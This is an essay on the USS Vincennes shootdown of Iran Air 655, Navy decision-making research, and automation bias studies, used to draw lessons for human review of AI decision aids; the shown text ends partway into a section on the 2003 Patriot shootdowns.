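# Lessons of naval tactical decision research for human oversight of AI decision aids

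## The USS Vincennes shootdown and the research it started

On 3 July 1988 the United States Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, and analysts later found from its recordings that it had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off to impact. The crew nevertheless believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The Navy then funded about ten years of research on how experienced officers judge unknown aircraft and ships, how stress and lack of time distort that judgement, and which training and displays help.

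The findings matter outside navies because many organisations now rely on decision aids, which are machines that sort, interpret or recommend while a person keeps the formal decision. A decision aid that uses machine learning or a language model, for instance to propose targets or summarise intelligence, is an AI decision-support system. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that the machine's proposal takes effect only if a person approves it. This safeguard assumes that the person will notice when the proposal, or the picture of the situation behind it, is wrong. On the Vincennes, a room full of trained people had accurate data in front of them and a few minutes to use it, but they still acted on a false picture.

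### The room, the radar and the radio query

The main record of that day's events is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Most writers call it the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.

A warship's crew makes tactical decisions in the combat information center, where data from the ship's sensors come together. Much of the work is identifying contacts, the aircraft or vessels that the sensors have detected, and judging whether they are threats. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that about a dozen pieces of information bear on that judgement, and that two or three alone seldom settle it. For example, officers generally discount an aircraft above 20,000 feet and worry about one below 10,000, but many threatening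 and harmless aircraft fly between those altitudes, as Flight 655 did for its last two minutes.

Aegis connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. It follows many aircraft at once, gives each a track number, and exchanges tracks with other ships over a data link. On the Vincennes, the captain and his senior officers sat facing four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the position, course and speed of contacts but could not show altitude in real time. To find a contact's altitude, an operator had to select, or "hook," the contact and read a number from a small text display at his own console. The display did not indicate whether the altitude was rising or falling.

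In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code in one of several modes. Mode II is military, but civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does little to distinguish them. A missing reply does not establish an aircraft's identity either. In his review of the Department of Defense report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had not replied in any mode.

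### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Gunboats had fired near the cruiser's helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on a group of them. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it within moments, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet.

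American ships in the Gulf had a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming out of Iran an assumed enemy until they learned otherwise. An operator therefore labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile", as Crowe's review records. The sailor who supervised identification checked the list of airline flights but did not find this one. Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, attributes this to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure in the short account *The Fog of War*.

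The same supervisor then misidentified the aircraft. He had hooked it as it left the runway and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds while he queried its transponder. His IFF set accepted replies only from within a certain range window, called the range gate, which an operator had to move by hand to follow a hooked aircraft. The gate therefore stayed at the airfield as the aircraft flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and according to Fogarty, a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas answered the query. At about 06:50 the supervisor saw Mode II, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

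The F-14 label spread quickly. Several men believed that the ship's signals-intelligence compartment had also reported an F-14, though the operator there later denied it. Another sailor tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screen. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who helped run the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he too became convinced that it was an F-14. In the same minute the forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks.

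Captain Will Rogers told his superior at 06:51 that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. His superior agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Around then one officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the airline pilots were probably not listening to the civil frequency because they were busy with their climb and air traffic control. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because his ship had detected none of the radar emissions that a fighter might give off.

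The altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator began to call out that it was descending. He repeated this in every gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence, beside him, passed the reports on without looking at his own display. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, some 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of descent. The airliner was 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing, when two missiles hit it.

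Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time Rogers kept his screen and attention on the gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings before Crowe did, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

### What Aegis got right

The recordings strongly indicate that the sensors worked correctly. They show the airliner climbing from 6,160 feet at 34 miles to 9,200 at 22, 11,230 at 16 and 12,370 at 12. Its only recorded IFF reply was Mode III, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned. The frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, also detected a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on his system's data alone.

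Aegis supplied accurate data that fitted an airliner well, but a person still had to infer what the aircraft was, so the crew did not overrule an identification by the system. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this "is still a matter for human judgment". Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) lists target classification among the functions that Aegis automated, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The crew could set rules by which the computer labelled contacts, and one such rule marked contacts at very high altitude flying at 1,150 knots or more as assumed enemies. Flight 655, at about 380 knots, was far too slow to meet that rule.

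The label "F-14", however, came from people. One sailor misread a reply and another typed the result into the system, after which everyone could see it on the big screen beside actual radar data. Crist described the effect as a "positive, authoritative identification". The adviser at Rogers's side said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". So the case is not a clear example of either blind faith in a machine or disregard of one.

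The captain of the Sides assessed the contact more accurately, though his ship was less capable than the Vincennes. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, he judged that it was not a threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and past experience. Cox adds that the captain thought it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed an Aegis cruiser must have better information.

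Both Fogarty and Crowe wanted changes to the equipment. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screen and making the IFF range gate follow the hooked aircraft. Crowe wanted the large screen to indicate "ascending" or "descending", and he recommended "additional human engineering" of the displays in general. He had tried a mock-up of the system with the Secretary of Defense, and both thought a captain needed a way to separate the crucial data from the rest without looking back and forth between screens. The recorded button presses support this view. In the last minute or so, the officer coordinating air defence kept pressing the wrong button and got the same prompt to select a weapon five times. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

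### The dispute over cause

Crowe did not think the crew's errors decided the outcome. He argued that if nobody had called the contact an F-14, it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It had left a partly military airfield during a gunfight, was flying straight at the ship, and answered no warnings. Even a climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could have attacked. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the surface fight and then letting an airliner fly into it.

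There are reasons to doubt this. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had also held his fire once already, at 20 miles, because the lack of radar emissions did not fit a fighter. He might have held it again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet, though nobody can know. The charge against Iran is also weaker than it looked in August 1988. The Vincennes had followed the gunboats into Iranian territorial waters, but officials at first cut this fact from the public version of the report, and Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters. Cox notes that Crowe later admitted the mistake.

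Crowe's argument does have force when applied to a contact's starting label. If a contact is assumed to be an enemy from the start, and no available sensor can prove otherwise within four minutes, that default does much to determine the decision before anyone looks at the evidence. Crist seems to have seen the problem, since he said he would have the instruction corrected.

Fogarty also tried to explain why several witnesses remembered a descent that never happened. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, he gave the opinion that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The two advisers called this process scenario fulfilment, in which a person who is sure what is happening bends new evidence until it fits. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had moved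 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June and flown a patrol on each of the next seven days. Fogarty also counted ten civilian flights on the airport's schedule for 3 July, but the crew seems not to have taken that number into account.

The crew's mistaken recollections later added to the confusion. Several men were certain they had seen an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such recollection, by the supervisor of the ship's air controllers, to the falling wreckage, which passed that height about 33 seconds after the first missile struck. The ship's report that day gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending.

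*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, rejected stress as the main explanation. It compared the recorded data statistically with what the witnesses recalled and agreed with Rogers that his crew had confused two aircraft. The Vincennes had at first tracked the airliner as number 4474. A minute later the system merged that track with one from the Sides and adopted the Sides's number, 4131. The number 4474 was then used for an American military aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. On this view, the crew lacked what engineers call negative feedback, a signal that would have exposed and corrected the mix-up.

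Cox presents the track-number story as established fact, but the evidence for it is mixed. Fogarty's timeline has an operator hooking track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and some of the crew later remembered a speed of 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. But the system dropped 4474 forty seconds later, about when the false reports of descent began or earlier, and the man who made those reports recalled that the number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. Fogarty concluded that no crossover of tracks had occurred on the data link. He suggested that the coordinator may have read out the falling range and listeners took it for altitude, or that the coordinator may have confused the two numbers on his display.

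Some displays make that sort of slip easier than others, and Ding looks for the cause in the display's design. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, pressed for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and he recalled screaming at his boss about the indicator, but he didn't get it. Operators therefore had to compare readings taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Ding blames the way the Navy bought software. RCA drew up a specification, the Navy reviewed it, and the two sides met once for a few hours, so the people who would use the screens had little say until it was too late to change them. The inquiry did not trace the causes beyond the ship, and Ding found no mention of RCA in its 153 pages.

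Jaffe's memories come from long after the event, and hindsight may have sharpened them. But Crowe, who had no stake in that quarrel, asked for nearly the same indicator six weeks after the shootdown. Crist's complaint that one quick look at the console would have revealed the climb is only partly right. A single altitude reading would have contradicted a report of 7,800 feet, but it takes two readings to see that an aircraft is climbing.

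According to Ding, the congressional hearings attributed the shootdown to human error, with stress and psychology as part of it. But the psychologists who testified did not blame stress alone. Richard Pew, who testified for the American Psychological Association, told the members that part of the problem was that engineers decide what to automate while they are setting a system's basic architecture, before anyone has studied how operators will perform with it.

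Staffing also mattered. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him and put a less experienced man in the coordinator's post. Fogarty found that the trusted officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Crist thought the change had removed a double check. These explanations are compatible. A tired and frightened operator is more likely to misread a display that makes the trend hard to see, and his mistake is more likely to reach the captain when nobody has the job of checking it.

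### The Stark, and the research programme

Fourteen months earlier, another captain in the same waters had made the opposite mistake. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi warplane approached the frigate USS Stark, whose captain did not believe it was a threat and did not engage it. Its missiles killed 37 sailors. (Hutchins and colleagues give the number as 27, a misprint.) The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the things on which Rogers had based his decision. Telling crews either to hold back or to fire sooner would have helped in only one of the two cases. Both captains needed a better way to tell a threat from a harmless aircraft in the time they had.

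In response, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, around 1990. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored it at first and the Office of Naval Research later. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the programme to both incidents, while the Office of Naval Research mentions only the Vincennes. TADMUS ran for most of the decade. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith reviewed its first seven years and planned a last phase that would combine its two strands, training and decision support. The research always focused on crowded coastal waters, where both disasters had happened. Contacts there were ambiguous, time was short and a mistake either way had serious consequences. Hutchins and colleagues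 argued that earlier decision aids suited this setting badly because their designers had concentrated on calculating the best option, when the hard part was working out what the contact was. They hypothesised that officers would make fewer errors with tools that matched the way experts already think. To test this, researchers ran experiments on the errors that officers make in simulated air defence and built a prototype display based on the results. The Office of Naval Research, judging a programme it had sponsored, has since credited TADMUS with having "revolutionized" the Navy's team training and with fundamentally changing the command systems on its ships.

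## How experienced officers judge an unknown aircraft, and how that judgement fails

Before the Navy could help a captain in Rogers's position, it had to find out how officers make such judgements. Most of an experienced officer's work is situation assessment, which means deciding what is going on. Once officers have settled that, they usually know what to do. This did not match the decision theory behind earlier aids, since experienced officers seldom list their options and pick the best.

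### Recognising a situation instead of scoring options

In the older theory, a person makes a decision by scoring options and choosing among them. Hutchins and colleagues set out the usual steps: describe the task, list every option, choose the criteria, weight each criterion, rate each option on each criterion, add up the results and take the option with the highest total. An option's total is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

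A related method, decision analysis, assigns probabilities to what might be true. Suppose a captain must decide whether to fire at an aircraft. Let p be the probability that it is attacking, A the loss from shooting down a harmless aircraft, and B the loss from letting an attacker through. The expected loss is (1 − p)A if he fires and pB if he holds fire, so he should fire when p is greater than A/(A + B).

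Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, drew a fire-or-hold diagram of this kind for a real incident and called it irrelevant. The formula is sound, but it takes p as given, and p is what the captain is struggling to work out. Klein also reported that operators avoided aids built on such methods because the methods did not match the way they thought.

Klein, a psychologist, had come to this view by interviewing commanders of fire crews about their most difficult urban fires. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options, though he and his colleagues had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare those. Klein used their accounts to build the recognition-primed decision model, in which a person recognises a situation as typical of a kind he knows. This recognition gives him sensible goals, cues to watch, expectations about what should happen next, and an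 action that usually works. If the stakes are high, he first imagines carrying out the action, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair the plan, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action, stopping at the first that will do. His expectations also protect him against error, because events that violate them suggest that his diagnosis was wrong.

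Klein and like-minded researchers called their field naturalistic decision making. A chapter title in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), one of the field's early collections, calls classical decision theory "an inappropriate standard" for judging or aiding most human decisions. Klein still accepted scoring for some decisions. He thought it would probably be a mistake to choose a site for nuclear waste by recognition, and he expected people to compare options when they have time, lack experience or must justify the choice to others.

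Naval researchers took two strategies of situation assessment from this work. In feature matching, people judge a situation by its similarity to ones they have met before, often without noticing that they are doing so. In story generation, they build a causal account that explains the evidence, usually because facts are missing or seem to contradict each other. The idea of story generation came from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, who arrange the trial evidence into a narrative and then look for the verdict that fits it. A juror's confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, whether another story would explain the evidence equally well, and how closely the story fits one of the available verdicts.

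### Fourteen incidents on Aegis cruisers

*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) examined which decision strategies anti-air warfare officers on Aegis cruisers use. Analysts identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents that officers had recalled, and 103 of those decisions were situation assessments. They coded about 87% of the assessments as feature matching and 13% as story generation.

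The other 80 decisions were choices of action. Officers made about 95% of them by recognition and compared several options in only 5%. Twenty of the 80 were meant to end the incident. The rest were meant to improve the officers' tactical position (24), manage resources (22) or get more information (14). A study of only the decision to fire would have missed most of what these officers were doing.

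The percentages are uncertain because the sample was small, at fourteen incidents, and an analyst had to decide from each officer's recollection which strategy the officer had used. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), accept that people cannot reliably explain why they made a decision, so an interviewer can only infer the process. Feature matching is especially hard to observe if it happens without awareness. The percentages also measure only how often officers used a strategy, not how often it gave them the right answer.

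Story generation may matter more than its 13% share suggests, since officers need it in the confusing cases. Klein describes a case from 1988, when an Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer with each orbit. They switched on their search radars, and then the leader locked his fire-control radar onto one of the ships. The cruiser's captain would have been within his rights to shoot. But when he tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack, he could not make the story work, while harassment explained everything he had seen. An attacker would not circle in plain view. He also would not leave his radar on while flying away from the target, because Iran was short of working radars and used them as little as possible.

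He still prepared for the possibility that he was wrong. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings, told his crew which manoeuvres would suggest that the F-4s had released a missile, and set a minimum range at which he would engage. His electronic warfare coordinator considered firing chaff to lure missiles away, but decided against it after working out in his head that the chaff might divert a missile towards the flagship. The F-4s eventually flew off.

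Klein says that cruiser was the Vincennes. He thinks Rogers judged Flight 655 in much the same way, by testing a story against the evidence. The IFF reply, the radio silence, the position away from the centre line of the air corridor, the take-off during a gun battle and the reported descent all fitted an attacking fighter, while most of them were hard to explain if the aircraft was an airliner. Two of those five cues, the F-14 IFF reply and the descent, were false. Testing a story is a good method, but it offers little protection when the evidence is wrong and the officer has no time to check it.

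### One contact at 14,000 feet

A single altitude reading can tell an officer almost nothing about an aircraft's intent. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of aircraft number 7022, which is at 14,000 feet, in the ambiguous middle band of altitudes. A minute later it is at 10,000 feet. The officer now knows that it is descending fast, which is a much better clue to its intent than either altitude.

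With the consoles of the time, he had to work out that change in his head. In the intervening minute he might have looked at three or four other contacts, each with up to a dozen items of data.

The remaining cues are ambiguous too. A low aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for some innocent reason. Threatening and harmless aircraft can carry the same radars. A pilot who does not respond to radio warnings may be attacking or trying to harass the ship, or may have no radio that can receive them.

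A crew can test its first idea about a contact without waiting for further readings, because the dozen or so variables include the contact's response to what the ship does. If the ship changes course and the aircraft turns to keep pointing at it, the aircraft's heading is probably not a coincidence. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, observed ten teams in pilot sessions, and only one tried this. A few teams illuminated an aircraft with fire-control radar, which can also provoke a revealing reaction, but mostly because they were about to shoot.

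### Errors in the simulator

Hutchins and colleagues report the main baseline experiment, which measured how well officers performed with displays that simulated those then in use. Twelve serving officers worked in six pairs, with one playing the commanding officer and the other the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. Other naval personnel, working for the experimenters, filled four supporting posts, because in pilot sessions experienced officers had performed worse when weak support teams passed them information late.

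After about an hour and a half of orientation and training, each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest on top of the background traffic. The researchers used transcripts of everything said to count "tactically significant" errors, meaning errors that might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. These included losing track of the situation, failing to defend the ship against a contact within weapon range, and breaking the rules of engagement.

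The mean number of errors was 14 and the range was 9 to 22, though it is unclear from the paper whether these figures are per scenario or per pair. On average, the officers took half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to send a warning. Only two involved wrongly firing at an aircraft. In both cases the fault was skipping steps before firing, and the aircraft may well have been proper targets.

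The experiment measured how well officers followed the process meant to prevent misidentification. It could not measure how often they misidentified a contact, because the scenarios had no definite ending or correct outcome. It also had no easier condition for comparison. Still, careless scoring and inexperience are unlikely explanations for the result, because the three naval experts who ranked the error counts agreed closely and the participants were experienced officers.

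Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, sorted the problems by probable cause. Many came from the limits of short-term memory. Officers confused track numbers, recalling 7033 as 7003. They misremembered whether a contact was climbing or descending, and whether it was approaching or moving away. They attributed one contact's behaviour to another, or thought the ship had acted against one contact when it had acted against a different one. Hutchins and Kowalski had seen a dangerous form of this confusion in the pilot sessions, where people repeatedly gave the number of a neutral aircraft in place of a declared hostile one during a single scenario, including when they ordered action against the hostile.

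Officers also made errors that a perfect memory would not have prevented. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout the scenario, regardless of new information. Others judged a contact on irrelevant data, such as old intelligence, similar contacts or the outcome of an unrelated event. Morrison and colleagues attribute the second error to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest, but keeping a first assessment despite new information fits that definition at least as well.

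### Stress, workload and expectation

Experienced officers in the San Diego laboratory mixed up track numbers and altitude trends, the same errors that investigators suspected on the Vincennes. The officers were in no danger, so such errors can occur without fear. The programme's name, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, obscures this because "stress" there covers at least three things: workload (how much a person must keep track of), time pressure (how soon they must act), and stress in the narrow sense (their reaction to danger, noise or scrutiny). Hutchins and Kowalski deliberately varied workload and ambiguity in these scenarios.

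Danger, noise and time pressure affect people differently. According to Klein, people in danger have the added task of managing their own trembling and shortness of breath, and they keep checking how well they are coping. Noise interferes with the inner speech people use to think. Under stress people also attend to fewer cues, which may help if they keep the important ones. A deadline pushes them towards simpler ways of choosing, and Klein cites experiments by John Payne and colleagues in which simple rules worked better under time pressure than persisting with a full analysis. Extra time therefore does not always help. Klein doubted that it would have saved Flight 655, since the crew might have used it to look at the same badly displayed information and reached the same conclusion.

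Klein also disputed scenario fulfilment, the idea that the crew's expectation of an attack had distorted their reading of the altitude data. He called this expectancy bias and argued that an operator could hardly see a trend on that display, because he had to watch the altitude figure for perhaps five to ten seconds to tell whether it was rising. He thought a mix-up with range or with another contact's number was a simpler explanation.

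This is a good objection to the claim that men saw a climb and perceived a dive, but it works less well against a broader version of the theory. A display that is hard to read leaves more room for expectation to influence the reading. Whichever slip started the false reports, nobody corrected it, although the right altitude was available on the consoles. The officers in the simulator who held on to their first assessments show that expectation can persist despite contrary data even outside combat.

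Klein's own report describes how this can happen to a reasonable person. Marvin Cohen, another decision researcher, pointed out that it often makes sense to explain away an awkward fact. If one pressure reading contradicts everything else, the gauge may well be broken. But a person under stress can lose count of how many facts he has explained away, and keep believing a story he should have dropped. On this account, scenario fulfilment can happen even when each explanation was sensible at the time and nobody saw things that weren't there.

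In 1993 Klein thought such biases mattered little outside the laboratory. One of his examples was a study of doctors diagnosing pneumonia. Biased estimates might lead a doctor to miss one case a year, and the doctor would correct the mistake when the patient failed to improve. But that correction depends on the patient coming back, and a captain who has fired a missile at a misidentified aircraft has no similar chance to correct his mistake.

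### When experience can be trusted

Sixteen years later Klein examined this question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for experiments in which intuitive judgement goes wrong. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory that supplies the answer. People should therefore trust an expert's intuition only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are connected with what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

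Kahneman and Klein contrast nurses, who can learn to spot infection in newborn babies before blood tests show it, with stock traders, who have no public information that reliably predicts a share's price. They also show that experience can teach people the wrong lesson, using the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

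Combat identification meets the first condition in part. Kahneman and Klein class warfare, like poker, as uncertain but valid, because better moves improve the odds. A contact's speed, radar emissions and changes of altitude are connected with its purpose. But an enemy can deliberately weaken that connection, and Klein notes that Iranian F-4s had sometimes flown just beneath airliners to hide.

The second condition is harder to meet. Hutchins and Kowalski let their scenarios end with the aircraft flying away because many real encounters end that way, and the crew never learns what the pilot intended. Before the shootdown, an Iranian F-14 had flown towards an American cruiser and turned back after a warning. The crew could conclude that the warning had stopped an attack, but a pilot who never meant to attack would have turned back too. When turning back seems to confirm a threat whether or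 not there was one, experience may make officers more confident without making them more skilled, much as it did for the physician.

Officers are probably skilled at one part of the task and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An officer handles routine traffic every day and can learn what it looks like, but he rarely, if ever, finds out whether he was right about the intentions of an ambiguous contact. Simulator training supplies feedback, though the "true" intention there is whatever the scenario's writer decided. An earlier review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, offers suggestive evidence for this split. It lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly, and identifying an object in a picture gives clearer feedback than judging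 what somebody plans to do.

The experts themselves can't easily tell which kind of judgement they are making. Their confidence is a poor guide, because it depends largely on whether the information is consistent and much less on its quality. Asking people about their mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, because they can only admit to errors they have found out about. Klein reviewed about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses, who admitted to 25 errors, and he attributed 21 of these to lack of experience.

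### What a machine's label does to the judgement

These studies did not test what happens when an officer must accept or reject a machine's identification, so applying them to AI decision-support systems requires an inference, though a fairly direct one. A person who must approve a proposed target formally has two options to compare, approving it or rejecting it. If he works as the naval officers did, he will instead ask whether the proposal looks like the sound ones he has seen before, and the machine's label will be one of the features he matches.

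The label may also arrive before the officer has looked at anything else, and so affect how he interprets the rest. Kahneman and Klein explain how anchoring works with an example about car prices. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 go on to give far higher estimates than people who are asked about $30,000. The higher figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, so people base their estimates on a biased sample of cars. They also deny that the first number influenced them. The word "hostile" on a screen could plausibly work the same way, by bringing hostile cases to mind for comparison.

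A reviewer who receives a conclusion also misses the expectations he would have formed by reaching it himself. In Klein's model, recognizing a situation creates expectations, and an expert discovers a mistake when one of them is violated. Klein warned that a decision maker may not know the strengths and weaknesses of a suggestion that comes from another person or a decision support system. The captain who decided that the F-4s were harassing him knew what would change his mind, but someone who approves a suggested label may not know what would show that it is wrong.

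Klein expected people to compare options properly when they have time and must justify their choice to others, as when reviewing a strike planned a day ahead. A long queue of proposals would remove those conditions, even if no single proposal is urgent.

A label that agrees with the data can also mislead the reviewer. If the machine worked from the same sensor data the reviewer is looking at, its label adds no independent evidence, but it makes the picture more consistent, which makes people more confident. Something similar happened on the Vincennes without a machine classifier. The spoken report, the tag on the large screen and the supposed word from signals intelligence looked like three sources identifying the aircraft as an F-14, but the only evidence behind them was one stray IFF reply.

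## Relying too much or too little on a machine

While Navy researchers studied officers who had to interpret raw data, psychologists working with NASA studied people who also received a machine's conclusion. They focused on airliner cockpits, where computers had begun to detect faults and recommend actions. The psychologists found that people often stopped checking their instruments once a computer was checking for them, and called this automation bias.

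In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described this bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person follows the machine's cues, or takes their absence to mean nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available information. An omission error happens when a person does nothing about a real problem because the machine raised no alert. A commission error happens when a person acts on a wrong cue without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

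Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, a loss of attention after a machine has worked well for a while. Complacency makes automation bias more likely, but it can last for years without causing an error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes former Tesla president Jon McNeill, who tested the company's Autopilot and found it almost flawless. He admitted becoming so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls.

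Confirmation bias starts from a belief the person already holds, so it can occur without a machine. In the Navy's simulator, some officers formed their own first assessment of a contact and kept it regardless of what they learned later.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's output even though it is better than human judgment. For example, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Army's Patriot missile system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles attacked at once.

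These labels describe what a person did but do not explain why. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same behaviour and training does not address all of them. An operator who misses a fault the machine did not announce may have trusted the machine too much, or may have had no time to look.

### Students and pilots in the simulator

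*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

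Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students doing the same task without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives these results as 41% and 3%. The low miss rate without the aid rules out ordinary inattention as the explanation for the aided group's misses. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although a correct instrument on the same screen contradicted it.

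On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid that failed on one event in five would have given no overall benefit, assuming students had relied on it just as heavily. The count also weights all events equally, which would be inappropriate in air defence, where one wrongly identified airliner can matter more than months of correct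 identifications.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would catch the errors, using 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair shared the monitoring but also solved arithmetic problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs did no better than the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no measurable difference, but explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors.

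Professional pilots also relied too much on automated warnings. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, the warning system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine because of the message. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

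Automation can also reduce the conversation that helps a crew catch mistakes. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments that compared electronic checklists containing automated cues with paper ones. Crews with the electronic checklists followed wrong cues more often and talked less before deciding.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

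Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode.

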